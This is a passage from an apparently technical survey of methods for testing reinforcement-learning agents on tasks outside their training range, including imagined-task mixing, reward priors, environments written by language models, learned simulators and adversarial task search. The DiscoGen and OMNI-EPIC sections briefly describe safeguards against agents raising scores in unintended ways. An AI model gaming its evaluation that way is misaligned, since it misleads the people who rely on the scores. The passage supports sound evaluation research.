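In a second grid, Lee and Chung moved the outer training goals inwards, so that some test goals lay in the gap between the two training groups and others lay beyond the outer group. With $\beta$ at 1 or 1.5, LDM mainly learned to reach goals in the gap. Raising $\beta$ further improved returns for goals beyond the outer group but lowered them for goals in the gap. As with DiAMetR's policies, no single setting of $\beta$ was best for both sets of test goals.

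The best $\beta$ therefore depends on where the test tasks lie, which the developer may not know. Lee and Chung say LDM needs no prior knowledge of the test tasks. But they tried five values of $\beta$, found that 1 suited most of their experiments, and chose 2 for the four-legged robot, where it improved the test returns. With $\beta = 1$, most of the robot's mixed goals ended up near the starting point, which gave them a reason for the change that didn't depend on the test.

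That happens because averaging many tasks cancels out their differences. If the training tasks are independent draws, the typical distance of a mixture from their centre, relative to that of a single training task, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\beta^2}{n+1}-\frac{\beta^2-1}{n}}$$

where "typical" means the root mean square. The number of tasks in the mixture matters as much as $\beta$:

| Tasks in the mixture | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 2$ | $\beta = 3$ |
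|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.35 |
| 14 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.79 |

A $\beta$ above 1 does not necessarily mean extrapolation. With 14 tasks, even $\beta = 3$ leaves the typical mixture closer to the centre than the typical training task. The four-legged robot's test goals lay in a ring between two groups of training goals, and $\beta = 2$ was needed just to get more mixtures into that gap. TAVT also uses $\beta = 2$ but usually mixes three tasks, which spreads its mixtures as widely as the training tasks.

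### Results with simulated robots

Lee and Chung ran three tests with simulated robots. The first used the ring of goals. In the second, the four-legged robot trained on walking in four directions at right angles and was tested on the diagonals. In the third, a running robot trained on target speeds below 0.5 and between 3 and 3.5, and was tested on speeds from 0.75 to 2.75. LDM had the highest returns on the held-out tasks in all three, apart from agents trained on the whole task range. All the held-out tasks lay in gaps between training tasks, so the second grid is the only test of LDM beyond the training range.

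LDM lost its lead in the running test because its test return fell during training, as practice on the real tasks came to dominate the policy. When only two of the 16 copies practised on imagined tasks, the return soon dropped to the level of RL². The agent had trouble learning the training tasks when five did, so Lee and Chung settled on four. A developer without test tasks could not see such a decline and would not know when to stop training.

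### TAVT's changes to the encoder and decoder

Kim and colleagues argue that LDM's imagined tasks often fail to capture what distinguishes one task from another. LDM also generates only rewards, so it cannot prepare an agent for new dynamics. To address both problems, their method, TAVT, keeps LDM's formula for the weights but trains the encoder and decoder differently.

One change makes distances between latent vectors meaningful. For each pair of training tasks, the encoder minimises

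$$\big(|z_i - z_j| - d(\mathcal{T}_i,\mathcal{T}_j)\big)^2,$$

where $d$ measures how much the two tasks differ in their rewards and next states. Without such a constraint, the vector halfway between those for speeds 1 and 3 need not represent anything like speed 2. In Kim and colleagues' plots, TAVT's latent vectors line up by target speed or body mass, and the held-out tasks fall into line too.

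A second loss, the penalty from the previous section, makes an imagined task encode back to its own latent vector. The encoder receives an imagined record that combines real states and actions with decoded rewards and next states.

TAVT also trains a *discriminator*, a network that learns to score real records higher than imagined ones, and the decoder learns to produce records that score higher. Kim and colleagues compared the decoder's predictions with the real rewards and next states of held-out tasks, and full TAVT had smaller errors than its reduced versions in all ten environments. The discriminator could have worked against the purpose of the method, because all the real records come from training tasks, and correct data from a new task should look different in some way.

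The imagined next states caused another problem. Errors in them made the agent overestimate its future returns, so TAVT blends each imagined next state $\hat s'$ with the real one $s'$ from the training task:

$$\hat s'_{\text{reg}} = \epsilon\,\hat s' + (1-\epsilon)\,s'$$

TAVT worked best with $\epsilon = 0.1$, where nine-tenths of each next state is real and the agent experiences only a tenth of the imagined change in dynamics. It did much better than LDM on robots with unfamiliar body masses, but without training on anything close to the full imagined dynamics.

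TAVT also uses mixtures to explore during the test. The agent acts for a while as if its task were one mixture, then switches to another, and uses what it finds to identify the real task. Switching every 5 steps kept the four-legged robot near its starting point, while switching every 200 steps took it far away but in only a few directions. Kim and colleagues chose to switch every 20 steps for the simulated robots.

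### Inner and outer goals

MetaWorld provides the clearest comparison between TAVT and LDM. A robot arm has to reach a goal or push an object to it. Kim and colleagues divided the box of possible goals into 125 smaller boxes, of which 27 form an inner block and 98 surround it. To test on inner goals, they trained agents on 50 goals from the surrounding boxes. To test on outer goals, they trained agents on 50 goals from the inner block. The ordinary test draws both training and test goals from the whole box. The scores are average success rates over five training runs:

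| Test | TAVT | LDM | VariBAD | RL² | Amago |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, ordinary | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Reach, inner goals | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Reach, outer goals | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| Push, ordinary | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Push, inner goals | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Push, outer goals | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.83 |

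TAVT has the highest score in every row, though it ties for first in two. It trained for 10 million steps, while LDM, variBAD and RL² trained for 100 million. Its lead over Amago, which uses a transformer network and no imagined tasks, is uncertain on outer Push goals, where the gap is 0.09 and the standard deviations are 0.08 for TAVT and 0.11 for Amago. On outer Reach goals, TAVT's lead is very large.

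LDM looks much weaker here than in its own paper. It beats variBAD on two of the four held-out tests and loses on the other two, averaging 0.79 to variBAD's 0.78. Since LDM is much like variBAD with imagined tasks added, those tasks seem to have made little difference. If so, TAVT's advantage must come from how it learns and decodes the latent vectors, or from its different base algorithm, and not from the mixing formula it shares with LDM.

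The outer goals are also fairly close to the inner block. Given the size of the box, the farthest is 0.034 units from the block for Reach and 0.022 for Push, where the box is 0.2 units wide. MetaWorld counts a trial as a success if the arm or object comes within a set distance of the goal. If that distance is larger than 0.034, an agent could pass every test by going to the nearest point of the inner block. The low scores of RL² and Amago show either that some agents failed to do this or that the benchmark requires them to get closer to the goal.

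### What TAVT's ablations separate

An *ablation* removes one part of a method to see how much it contributes. Kim and colleagues did this for the running robot with held-out speeds and for a walking robot with held-out body masses. Returns fell when they removed the imagined tasks, and when they replaced TAVT's losses with plain reconstruction and dropout, as in LDM. Removing the discriminator and the encode-back loss together also lowered returns, but this doesn't show which of the two matters.

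Another ablation compared $\beta$ values of 1, 2 and 3 in three environments, and 2 was best in all of them. With $\beta = 1$ the four-legged robot explored only the area near the start, and with $\beta = 3$ it went beyond the region of possible goals, which is consistent with the spreads of 0.71 and 1.35 in the earlier table. TAVT uses the same $\beta$ for training and exploration, though the best value for one may not be the best for the other.

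In the hardest of TAVT's robot tests, the agent trains on only two walking directions, 0° and 90°, and is tested on 45°, 135° and 315°. With two tasks and $\beta = 2$, each weight lies between −0.5 and 1.5. If the latent vectors are evenly spaced by angle, the mixtures run from −45° (the same direction as 315°) to 135°, so two of the test directions are exactly at the ends of the range. If the decoder instead mixes the rewards in proportion to the weights, the mixtures cover only −18° to 108°. TAVT did well on this test where other methods struggled, but the explanation depends on which of these two assumptions is closer to the truth.

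### Mixing parts of tasks

Suyoung Lee, who co-wrote the LDM paper, later criticised its imagined tasks as too similar to the training tasks. In *Parameterizing Non-Parametric Meta-Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Subtask Decomposition* (2023), Lee, Cho and Sung point out that LDM can move a goal but cannot prepare an agent for a different kind of task. Their method, SDVT, describes each task as a set of proportions of learned subtasks. Picking up an object and placing it might be half gripping and half placing, while sweeping it into a hole might be half gripping and half pushing. SDVT draws new proportions at random and decodes them into rewards, again with dropout.

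They tested it on five kinds of MetaWorld task that were absent from training. The agents trained on either 10 or 45 other kinds. Each version of SDVT has a counterpart that learns the subtasks but does not train on imagined tasks. Success rates on the held-out kinds were:

| Method | 10 training kinds | 45 training kinds |
|---|---|---|
| VariBAD | 14.1% | 22.1% |
| LDM | 19.8% | 24.8% |
| Subtasks only, at most 5 | 26.2% | 25.4% |
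| SDVT, at most 5 subtasks | 33.4% | 31.2% |
| Subtasks only, one per training kind at most | 30.8% | 23.0% |
| SDVT, one per training kind at most | 32.8% | 28.1% |

The table only partly supports Lee and colleagues' claim that SDVT's lead comes from its imagined tasks. After training on 10 kinds, the agents that only learned subtasks were already well ahead of LDM, and imagined tasks added 7 points in one version and 2 in the other. After training on 45 kinds, imagined tasks added 5 or 6 points and accounted for most of the lead. The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap in only one of the four comparisons, the one for the version with at most five subtasks trained on 45 kinds. Even that gain may not come entirely from the imagined tasks, because SDVT also has a network layer that its counterparts lack.

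LDM again leads variBAD by 6 and 3 points, which is small compared with the uncertainty. All the methods had trouble placing an object on a shelf, because the agent cannot observe the shelf and no training task contains one. Mixing familiar subtasks in new proportions does not help with a subtask that is not among them.

### Choosing where to aim

LDM, TAVT and SDVT draw their mixtures at random, but *Curriculum reinforcement learning with measurable task representation learning* (2026) directs them towards a known target task. It selects tasks on which the agent already gets a high enough return, ranks them by how close their latent vectors are to the target's, and moves each vector part of the way towards the target's. The decoder then turns each new vector into task parameters rather than rewards, so the agent can practise the task in the real simulator, with real rewards and dynamics.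 A tester could use the same procedure to make a series of test tasks that lead from the training range to a chosen task outside it, and see where the agent begins to fail.

The choice of direction matters even when there is no known target. When Jeong and colleagues replaced PLATO's outward push with a push in a random direction, returns on held-out tasks fell in five of six task families but rose in the sixth, where a humanoid robot walks in a new direction. Pushing away from the centre is a good guess when the held-out tasks extend the training range, as they do in PLATO's tests. It would be a poor guess when they lie in a gap in the middle of that range, as with LDM's ring of held-out goals, because it can move an outer goal even further from the gap.

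## Test tasks from fixed priors, language models and learned simulators

LDM can move a goal and SDVT can change the proportions of known subtasks, but neither can add something that no training task contains, such as a shelf. Researchers can avoid this limit by writing a rule for sampling reward functions, having a language model program new environments, or using a simulator that a neural network has learned from recordings or videos.

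This freedom makes it harder to be sure that a task is valid. A generated task may be impossible, or so easy that every agent passes. Its reward may also not match its description. In any of these cases, an agent's score does not show how well the agent generalises.

### Drawing reward functions from fixed families

A *reward prior* is a probability distribution over reward functions that a researcher chooses in advance. Frans, Park and colleagues use one in *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings* (2024) to train an agent from recorded movements without reward labels. Their method, FRE, draws each training reward from one of three families with equal probability.

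In the first family, the agent gets −1 at every step until it reaches a goal state taken from the recordings. In the second, the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers that describe the state. The weights lie between −1 and 1, and each has a 90% chance of being set to zero, so most of these rewards depend on only a few numbers. In the third, the reward is the output of a small neural network with random weights.

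An encoder compresses 32 states and their rewards into a latent vector, from which a decoder learns to predict the rewards of eight other states. The policy receives the latent vector and learns to maximise the reward it encodes. At test time, 32 states labelled with a new reward are enough for the encoder to produce a latent vector, which the policy uses without further training.

The goal family offers some protection against impossible tasks, because every goal is a state from the recordings. Some tasks are still trivial. If 27 numbers describe the state, about 6% of the weighted sums have every weight set to zero, so the reward is always zero and all policies are equally good. Nobody has a particular behaviour in mind when a reward is drawn from a prior, so it can't reward the wrong thing, but it may also have nothing to do with any task that people care about.

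### Testing on rewards of other shapes

The main test used a four-legged robot in a maze, with scores from 0 to 100:

| Test reward | FRE | Forward-backward | Successor features | OPAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 48.8 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 19.4 |
| Move in a given direction | 55.2 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 39.4 |
| Random noise pattern | 21.3 | 9.7 | 8.5 | 27.3 |
| Hand-designed paths (average of 3) | 63.9 | 46.8 | 18.4 | 62.5 |

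Like MetaBFM, the forward-backward method and successor features treat rewards as weighted sums of learned features. OPAL learns a set of skills, tries ten of them on the test task and keeps the best, an advantage the other methods lack.

FRE's lead is largest on the two test rewards that closely resemble a training family. The goals resemble one by design, and the reward for velocity in a given direction does because it is a weighted sum of the robot's velocities. The noise pattern and the paths have shapes that FRE did not train on, and on these it does no better than OPAL. It still beats the forward-backward method on average, but the path scores vary widely between training runs. In a separate test where two simulated robots had to walk or run, the forward-backward method did much better than FRE, scoring 64 and 51 against 34 and 20.

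Frans and colleagues also trained agents in the maze on every combination of the three families, with the same amount of training each time. The agent trained on all three had the highest total score, 47.3, which they take as a sign that performance grows with the diversity of rewards. But leaving out the random networks lowered the total only to 46.9, while leaving out the weighted sums lowered it to 33.8 and leaving out the goals to 32.3.

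The random networks contributed little, although in theory they are the most general family. Frans and colleagues argue that they broadly cover the possible test rewards because a large enough network can approximate any function. Yet an agent trained only on random networks scored −6.6 on moving in a given direction. A network with the right weights could produce almost any reward, but random weights may rarely produce one close to the test reward. The test reward would then be like the one-in-a-billion tasks discussed earlier.

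### Choosing a reward prior

Frans and colleagues call their choice of families somewhat ad hoc. In *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, Ollivier (2025) notes that it is unclear how much performance depends on the random-network prior, and proposes priors that assume less about the task. One is white noise, which gives every state an independent random reward. Another makes rewards similar in states that are one step apart. A third scatters $k$ goals over the environment.

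This third prior picks $k$ random states from the recordings as goals and gives all other states zero reward. Each goal's reward is a random weight divided by how often that state occurs in the recordings, times a constant that sets the overall scale. The weights can be negative, so some "goals" are places to avoid. With $k=1$ and a positive weight, this is an ordinary goal-reaching task. As $k$ grows, with suitable weights and scaling, the reward function approaches white noise. A tester could therefore raise $k$ step by step to see where an agent trained on single goals begins to fail.

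Ollivier shows how to train directly for such priors, and for mixtures of them, but warns that white noise and similar dense priors can lead to narrow features when used alone. Mixing priors should give a better chance of covering the unknown test tasks.

Methods that use weighted sums of learned features have a built-in prior, because they train on rewards made from random weight vectors. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that on a standard set of simulated robots, forward-backward policies reach about 80% of the performance of agents trained on the test task itself. According to *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026), a perfectly trained policy is optimal for any reward that is an exact weighted sum of the learned features. Such a reward is already in the agent's training range, even if a person wrote it, so a tester who wants new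 tasks needs rewards that cannot be written as such a sum.

The distribution of the weight vectors also matters. Grigsby and colleagues point out that many methods take these vectors from the features of recently visited states, which implicitly prepares the agent for goal-reaching tests. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) instead learns the features by predicting the next state, which does not require choosing a class of rewards first.

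Most of these methods rely on labelled states. Bagot (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, objects that such states do not exist when the reward comes from a source such as a user's live feedback, and proposes that the agent find the reward by exploring. A good score with labelled states is therefore not evidence that the agent could find a hidden goal.

### Reward machines

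A reward that depends only on the current state cannot express an instruction such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square", because the reward must also depend on what the agent has already done. A *reward machine* tracks this by dividing the task into stages, which here are the start, "ball reached" and "finished". At each step, a program lists the facts that hold, such as "the agent is in front of a ball". When the list includes the fact required by the current stage, the machine moves to the next stage. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the last stage.

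A reward machine is a small diagram, so a program can easily create and edit it. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) use this to generate tasks together with levels, which are grids of up to six rooms with doors, keys, balls and squares. Their method, ATLAS, draws tasks of one to five steps and can then mutate them by replacing a required fact or by adding or removing a stage. It can also mutate the level, for example by moving an object or adding a room. ATLAS trains the agent on pairs of tasks and levels with high estimated regret, an approach the next section explains.

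When Furelos-Blanco and colleagues drew tasks and levels independently, only 2.7% of the pairs were solvable. A task might, for example, require opening a red door in a level without doors. Even a perfect agent would fail more than 97% of such a test. Allowing tasks to mention only objects in the level raised the solvable share to 83.4%. The rest were still unsolvable for reasons such as a key that the agent could not reach.

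Unsolvable tasks also hinder training. Agents trained on random pairs learned almost nothing when 2.7% of the pairs were solvable, but when 83.4% were, they solved about 92% of a hand-designed test set. They did as well as agents trained on pairs that ATLAS selected, so ATLAS's large advantage in the first setting came mainly from filtering out impossible tasks. The test set contains 150 problems, including one where the agent must leave a certain door locked because opening it makes the task impossible.

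One kind of mutation in ATLAS guarantees a solvable task. If an agent completes two of four stages and then runs out of time, ATLAS can end the task at the second stage, which gives a task the agent has just solved. ATLAS can also start a new task from the situation the agent reached, but that task may be unsolvable, for example because the agent has already opened the wrong door. These mutations were rare among the tasks that ATLAS kept. A tester could still use the first kind to build a test for a different agent, with the recorded run as proof that each task has a solution.

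Trivial tasks are possible here too. In the published example of the ball and the square, the agent starts directly in front of a ball, so the first half of the task is complete before it moves. Every agent would have passed a task that consisted of only that half.

### Environments written by a language model

ATLAS can only combine objects and facts that its designers programmed. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) removes this restriction by having a language model write the environment's code.

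OMNI-EPIC keeps an archive of tasks that robots have learned or failed to learn. To create a new task, it picks one from the archive at random, finds the most similar tasks and prompts a language model to propose a task that is new, interesting and suitably difficult. A language model then turns the proposal into Python code for a physics simulator. The code sets up the scene, updates it at each step, calculates the reward and determines when the episode ends. If the task is to cross a bridge with moving segments, the code should place the robot at one end, move the segments, reward progress across the bridge and end the episode if the robot falls off.

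Each new task has to pass several checks:

1. **Does the code run?** If it does not, the error message goes back to the language model, which has up to five attempts to repair it.
2. **Is the task new?** A language model compares it with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it if the difference is uninteresting.
3. **Can a robot learn it?** A robot trains on the task, starting from the policy for the most similar task that a robot has already learned.
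4. **Did the robot succeed?** A separate function, which the language model writes along with the environment, checks the result.

If the robot fails, the language model can change the reward or simplify the scene before OMNI-EPIC archives the task as a failure. In one published run, robots learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and OMNI-EPIC discarded 1 as uninteresting.

The separate success function is meant to catch rewards that encourage the wrong behaviour. For "run forward", the reward may depend on speed and natural leg movements, while the success function only checks whether the robot has gone far enough. Training does not use the success function, so the robot has little opportunity to exploit mistakes in it. But the same language model writes both the reward and the success function, so if it misunderstands the task, both may contain the same mistake.

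In a study with 50 participants, people's judgements agreed with the success function 72.7% of the time. The function also counted 72.7% of the trained tasks in the published run (16 of 22) as successes. If people saw successes at about that rate, a function that always returned "success" would have agreed with them about as often, so the result would be weak evidence that the function is accurate. Faldor and colleagues also considered having a model judge success from images, but found such models too inaccurate at the time.

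OMNI-EPIC generates training tasks and trains a specialist for each one. Faldor and colleagues present no evidence that a robot trained on some of the tasks can do others, but the 16 learned tasks could still serve as a test for another robot. If the success function is right, each task's specialist shows that it can be solved, as in *Building2Building*. The six failed tasks are less useful because the checks don't show whether each was too hard, impossible or wrongly coded.

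A tester would also need a different check for novelty. OMNI-EPIC compares a task with its own archive, not with the training of the agent under test. A language model's novelty ratings do not always match what is new to a robot. Faldor and colleagues note that a robot trained in one environment may fail in another that differs only in colour, a change that a language model might well rate as uninteresting.

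### Tasks assembled from tested parts

A generator can avoid many coding errors by combining parts that people have already written and tested. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds tasks this way for language-model agents that design machine-learning algorithms. In one task, the agent writes part of a reinforcement learning algorithm, tries it in two environments and gets a score for how well it works in two others.

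Their generator, DiscoGen, builds each task from a short configuration file. The file specifies the field of machine learning, the parts of the code that the agent may change and the datasets for development and testing. (In reinforcement learning, environments take the place of datasets.) For a field with $m$ changeable parts, $d$ datasets and $b$ versions of the code, the number of tasks is

$$N = 6b\,(2^m - 1)\,(3^d - 2^{d+1} + 1).$$

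The 6 comes from multiplying three ways of scoring by two starting points for the agent's code. The next factor is the number of ways to choose at least one part to change. The last is the number of ways to assign each dataset to development, testing or neither, with at least one each for development and testing. Predicting greenhouse gases has two parts, four datasets and one version of the code, which gives $6 \times 3 \times 50 = 900$ tasks.

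DiscoGen can produce about 99 billion tasks, but 98% of them come from one of its 14 fields, multi-agent reinforcement learning. That field has 17 datasets, which DiscoGen can divide up in 129 million ways, so most of the total comes from dividing the same datasets differently, not from different kinds of problem. A tester who drew tasks uniformly would get almost nothing from the other 13 fields, so Goldie and colleagues recommend balancing the sample across fields.

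Every task has a solution, because a standard version of each changeable part already exists. In half of the configurations, the agent starts from the standard version and could pass a test that only requires working code by submitting it unchanged. A useful test therefore has to compare the algorithm's performance with the standard version's.

DiscoGen also guards against agents that raise their score in unintended ways. Before the final test, it restores the files the agent was not supposed to change. It creates the code for the test datasets only after the agent has finished, so the agent cannot tailor its algorithm to them.

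Goldie and colleagues used generated tasks to improve an agent's instructions, then tested the agent on hand-selected tasks, some from fields not used to improve the instructions. Instructions based on 30 generated tasks scored higher than instructions based on one, by 102 Elo points in familiar fields and 41 in held-out fields. Under the usual formula for Elo, a rating system from chess, the agent with the better instructions would win about 64% of comparisons in familiar fields and 56% in held-out ones. For the held-out fields, the confidence intervals overlap, so the evidence that the improvement carries over to them is weak.

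### Practising in a learned simulator

Some environments are too complicated to program. A *world model* is a neural network that learns to simulate an environment by predicting what the agent will observe after each action. In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) trained agents entirely inside world models of seven Procgen games and tested them in the real games.

The dataset for each game contained a million steps of expert, mediocre and random play on 200 levels. The world model learned to predict the next image from the last four images and actions, and another network learned to predict the rewards and the end of the episode. The agent then trained on short runs generated by the world model, each starting from a recorded image. The method, IMAC, favoured starting images and run lengths that still seemed to offer the agent much to learn.

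On real levels outside the original 200, IMAC had an average return of 4.99 across the seven games. Agents that imitated the recorded play averaged 3.91, and agents that practised in the same world models, but with random starting images and run lengths, averaged 4.03. Most of IMAC's gain over imitation therefore came from choosing what to practise.

These results come from new levels made by the same generator, so they are not evidence of generalisation beyond the training range. The imagined tasks probably didn't go far beyond that range either. Each run started in one of the 200 training levels and was short (15 steps in one comparison version, 5 to 22 in another), so there was little time to move outside the recorded part of the level.

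Short runs can also make a task impossible. If the exit of a maze is 40 moves away, no policy can reach it in 22 steps. The network that predicts rewards may place a reward where the real game has none. As with DiAMetR, the test in the real environment would reveal any lasting harm.

### Testing robots in generated video

Testing an agent inside a learned simulator requires evidence that its scores there match its scores in reality. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind collected such evidence with more than 1,600 trials on a real two-armed robot. Earlier systems, including WorldGym and Ctrl-World, used world models to evaluate robots on tasks like those in training. This study also altered the scenes to test the robot outside its training distribution.

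The simulator is a version of Veo, Google's video generator, with extra training on robot recordings. To create a new scene, the researchers use an image editor to change a photograph from the robot's overhead camera, for example by adding a pink brush, and change the instruction to match. A version of Veo fills in the views from the other three cameras. The robot's policy then chooses movements, Veo generates the resulting video, and a person decides whether the robot completed the task within eight seconds.

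Veo learned from a huge collection of ordinary videos as well as robot data, so it can simulate objects that the robot's policy never trained on. IMAC's world models and agents, by contrast, learned from the same 200 levels.

Choromanski and colleagues tried four kinds of change: a coloured cloth as background, a small unfamiliar toy as a distraction, a large one, and an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. They then rebuilt the altered scenes as closely as possible with real objects. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that toys would hurt performance the least, a new background more, and a new object the most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, but this figure is uncertain because there were so few kinds of change.

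They also measured ranking errors with the *mean maximum rank violation*. For each kind of change, this metric takes the largest real difference in success rate between that kind and any other that the simulator ranked in the wrong order relative to it. It then averages these differences over all four kinds. The result was 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the simulator swapped only one pair, the real success rates of that pair differed by 12 percentage points.

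The simulator also predicted well which of five policies would do best with a new background or a distracting toy. It was less informative for new objects, because every policy did badly with them, but the videos helped to explain these failures. For example, when told to pick up the pink brush, the robot reached for a familiar banana.

Predicted success rates were lower than real ones, in both ordinary and altered scenes. The simulator is therefore more reliable for comparing policies or kinds of change than for estimating how often a robot will succeed. Errors in the generated video may explain part of the difference. Veo has trouble with contact between objects, especially small ones, and in one video a new object appeared while the gripper was handling another. Such errors can make a policy fail in the simulator when it would have worked in reality.

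The simulator is most useful where a real test would be dangerous. Choromanski and colleagues generated scenes with hazards and had a language model discard those where the danger was obvious from the instruction and image alone. In one of the remaining scenes, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly and touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors still on it. Both failures recurred when the researchers rebuilt the scenes with props, so they were not artefacts of the video. The researchers do not report how many simulated failures they tried to reproduce, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

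## Searching for tasks on which the agent fails

Searching for the worst tasks finds failures much sooner than sampling tasks at random, but the share of failures among the tasks found is not the agent's failure rate. To estimate that rate, a tester has to sample tasks at random from a stated distribution or correct for the search. For example, researchers who tested robots in generated video picked hazardous scenes because those seemed likely to go wrong. The failures they found show that the robot can touch a person's hand, but not how often it would.

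### Correcting for the search

Suppose that 1% of tasks are hard and the agent fails on half of them, but it never fails on the other 99%. Its overall failure rate is 0.5%. A tester who runs 200 random tasks sees one failure on average and has a 37% chance of seeing none. Another tester uses a program that recognises hard tasks to choose 100 hard tasks and 100 easy ones. This tester sees about 50 failures, a rate of 25%, which is fifty times the true rate.

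*Importance sampling* corrects the result by reweighting it, as for an in-support shift, with the search distribution in place of the training distribution. Hard tasks make up 1% of the target distribution and 50% of the test, so each has a weight of 0.02. Each easy task has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The corrected estimate is

$$\frac{50 \times 0.02 + 0 \times 1.98}{200} = 0.005,$$

which is the true rate.

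The corrected estimate is right on average, but a single estimate can be far off when the agent fails on tasks that the search rarely selects. Suppose the agent also fails on 1% of the easy tasks, making its true failure rate about 1.5%. There is a 37% chance that the 100 easy tests include no such failure, which leaves the estimate near 0.5%. Each failure they do include adds a percentage point.

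The weights also depend on the target distribution. If that is the training distribution, a goal outside the disc has zero weight, so failures there do not count. To report a failure rate outside the training range, the tester first has to choose a distribution over tasks there.

### Rare failures of robots

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) used both kinds of test on a simulated humanoid that has to stand without falling. The median of five trained agents fell once in 110,000 episodes. A random test would need more than 300,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of including a fall, more than the agent's whole training used.

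One search uses a network that predicts, from the starting pose, how likely the agent is to fall. The network learns from episodes earlier in training, when the agent fell more often. The search draws many random poses, runs the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent falls, which took about 33 episodes. A simpler search, which retried the poses from which the agent had fallen in training, took about 10,000 episodes. The simpler search found no falls for one of the five agents, because that agent had learned to handle those poses but could still fall from others.

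Estimating the failure rate took much longer than finding one fall. Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 weighted episodes, compared with 510,000 random ones, to get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. An estimate has to account for every common kind of failure, not just the first one found. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that methods that look for individual failures usually cover only a limited part of them.

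He, Tian and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to a four-legged robot on uneven ground in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*. On random terrain, the robot's original policy fails in 3.58 of 10,000 runs, or about 43 times in 119,920 runs. When a risk model chose the terrain, the policy failed at least 681 times in that many runs. The risk model also chose the training data for an improved policy, so if it wrongly rates some terrain as safe, the improved policy is rarely trained or tested there.

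Unequal weights also make a small test less informative. He et al. tested a real robot arm in 50 weighted trials, which they calculate give about as much information as 12 equally weighted ones. The estimated failure rate fell from 11.15% to 3.72% after the improvement, but both figures are imprecise because the effective number of trials is so small.

### AdMRL

The searches above use a network to pick risky tasks from a set of candidates. *Model-based Adversarial Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) presents AdMRL, which instead calculates how to change a task to make it harder for the agent. It does this during training, so that the agent practises on the hardest tasks in a known family.

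In one family, a four-legged robot has to move at a target velocity. The task parameter $\psi$ consists of two numbers, the target speeds along the two axes of the floor. AdMRL knows the formula that turns $\psi$ into a reward, whereas DiAMetR's adversary searches among learned latent vectors. What AdMRL has to learn is the dynamics, which are the same for every task. It repeats four steps:

1. It trains a policy for the current target velocity entirely inside the learned dynamics model.
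2. It runs the robot in the real simulator and uses the data to improve both the model and the policy, until the policy is close to the best possible for this task.
3. It compares the real returns of the policies from steps 1 and 2. The difference, the *suboptimality gap* $\mathcal{L}$, is the regret of the policy from step 1.
4. It changes the target velocity slightly in the direction that increases this gap fastest.

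The last step is

$$\psi \leftarrow \Pi_\Psi\!\left(\psi + \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \psi}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change and $\Pi_\Psi$ moves $\psi$ back to the nearest permitted value if it has left the permitted range $\Psi$.

The derivative is hard to calculate because a new target velocity changes both the reward and the policy from step 1. Retraining that policy for every small change would be slow. AdMRL instead uses the fact that, at the best policy, no small adjustment of the policy's parameters raises the return in the model. This must remain true when the target changes slightly, which determines how the parameters must shift (by the implicit function theorem).

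In one experiment, Lin and colleagues trained the robot on target velocities in the square $[-3,3]^2$ and tested it on the edge of the larger square $[-5,5]^2$, at least 2 units outside the training range. They compared AdMRL with two versions of the method that drew training tasks at random, either evenly from the training square or from a bell curve around its centre. The robot could collect 6,000 practice samples on each test task. AdMRL had much lower regret on these tasks than either version, though the results are shown only in heat maps and curves, without exact figures. Its dynamics model also made smaller errors there, probably because it had learned from faster movement.

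AdMRL searched only inside the smaller square, and the researchers chose the test tasks themselves. The experiment is evidence that practising on the hardest tasks inside the training range improves performance outside it. The gradient steps may not have been necessary, though. In a related family with three task parameters, AdMRL soon moved to the edge of the permitted range, so drawing training targets at random from the edge might have worked as well.

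A tester could apply the method to a trained agent by widening the range of the task parameter and following the gradient towards larger regret. Each step would require training a near-optimal policy for one more task, and the search could stop at a task that is worse than its neighbours but not the worst overall. The search also needs a reward formula that varies smoothly with the task parameter. Lin and colleagues point out that without a known family of rewards, it is hard even to define the worst case.

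### Why searching for low return finds impossible tasks

As with DiAMetR's unreachable goals, the task with the lowest return may be one that nobody could do, so AdMRL maximises regret instead. Suppose a program designs mazes, and the agent's return is 1 if it reaches the goal and 0 otherwise:

| Maze | Agent's average return | Best possible return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 |
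| Long winding corridor | 0.20 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Goal behind solid walls | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A search for the lowest return picks the maze with the walled-in goal, while a search for the highest regret picks the corridor. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) saw the first outcome when a program that minimised the agent's return built mazes with unreachable goals.

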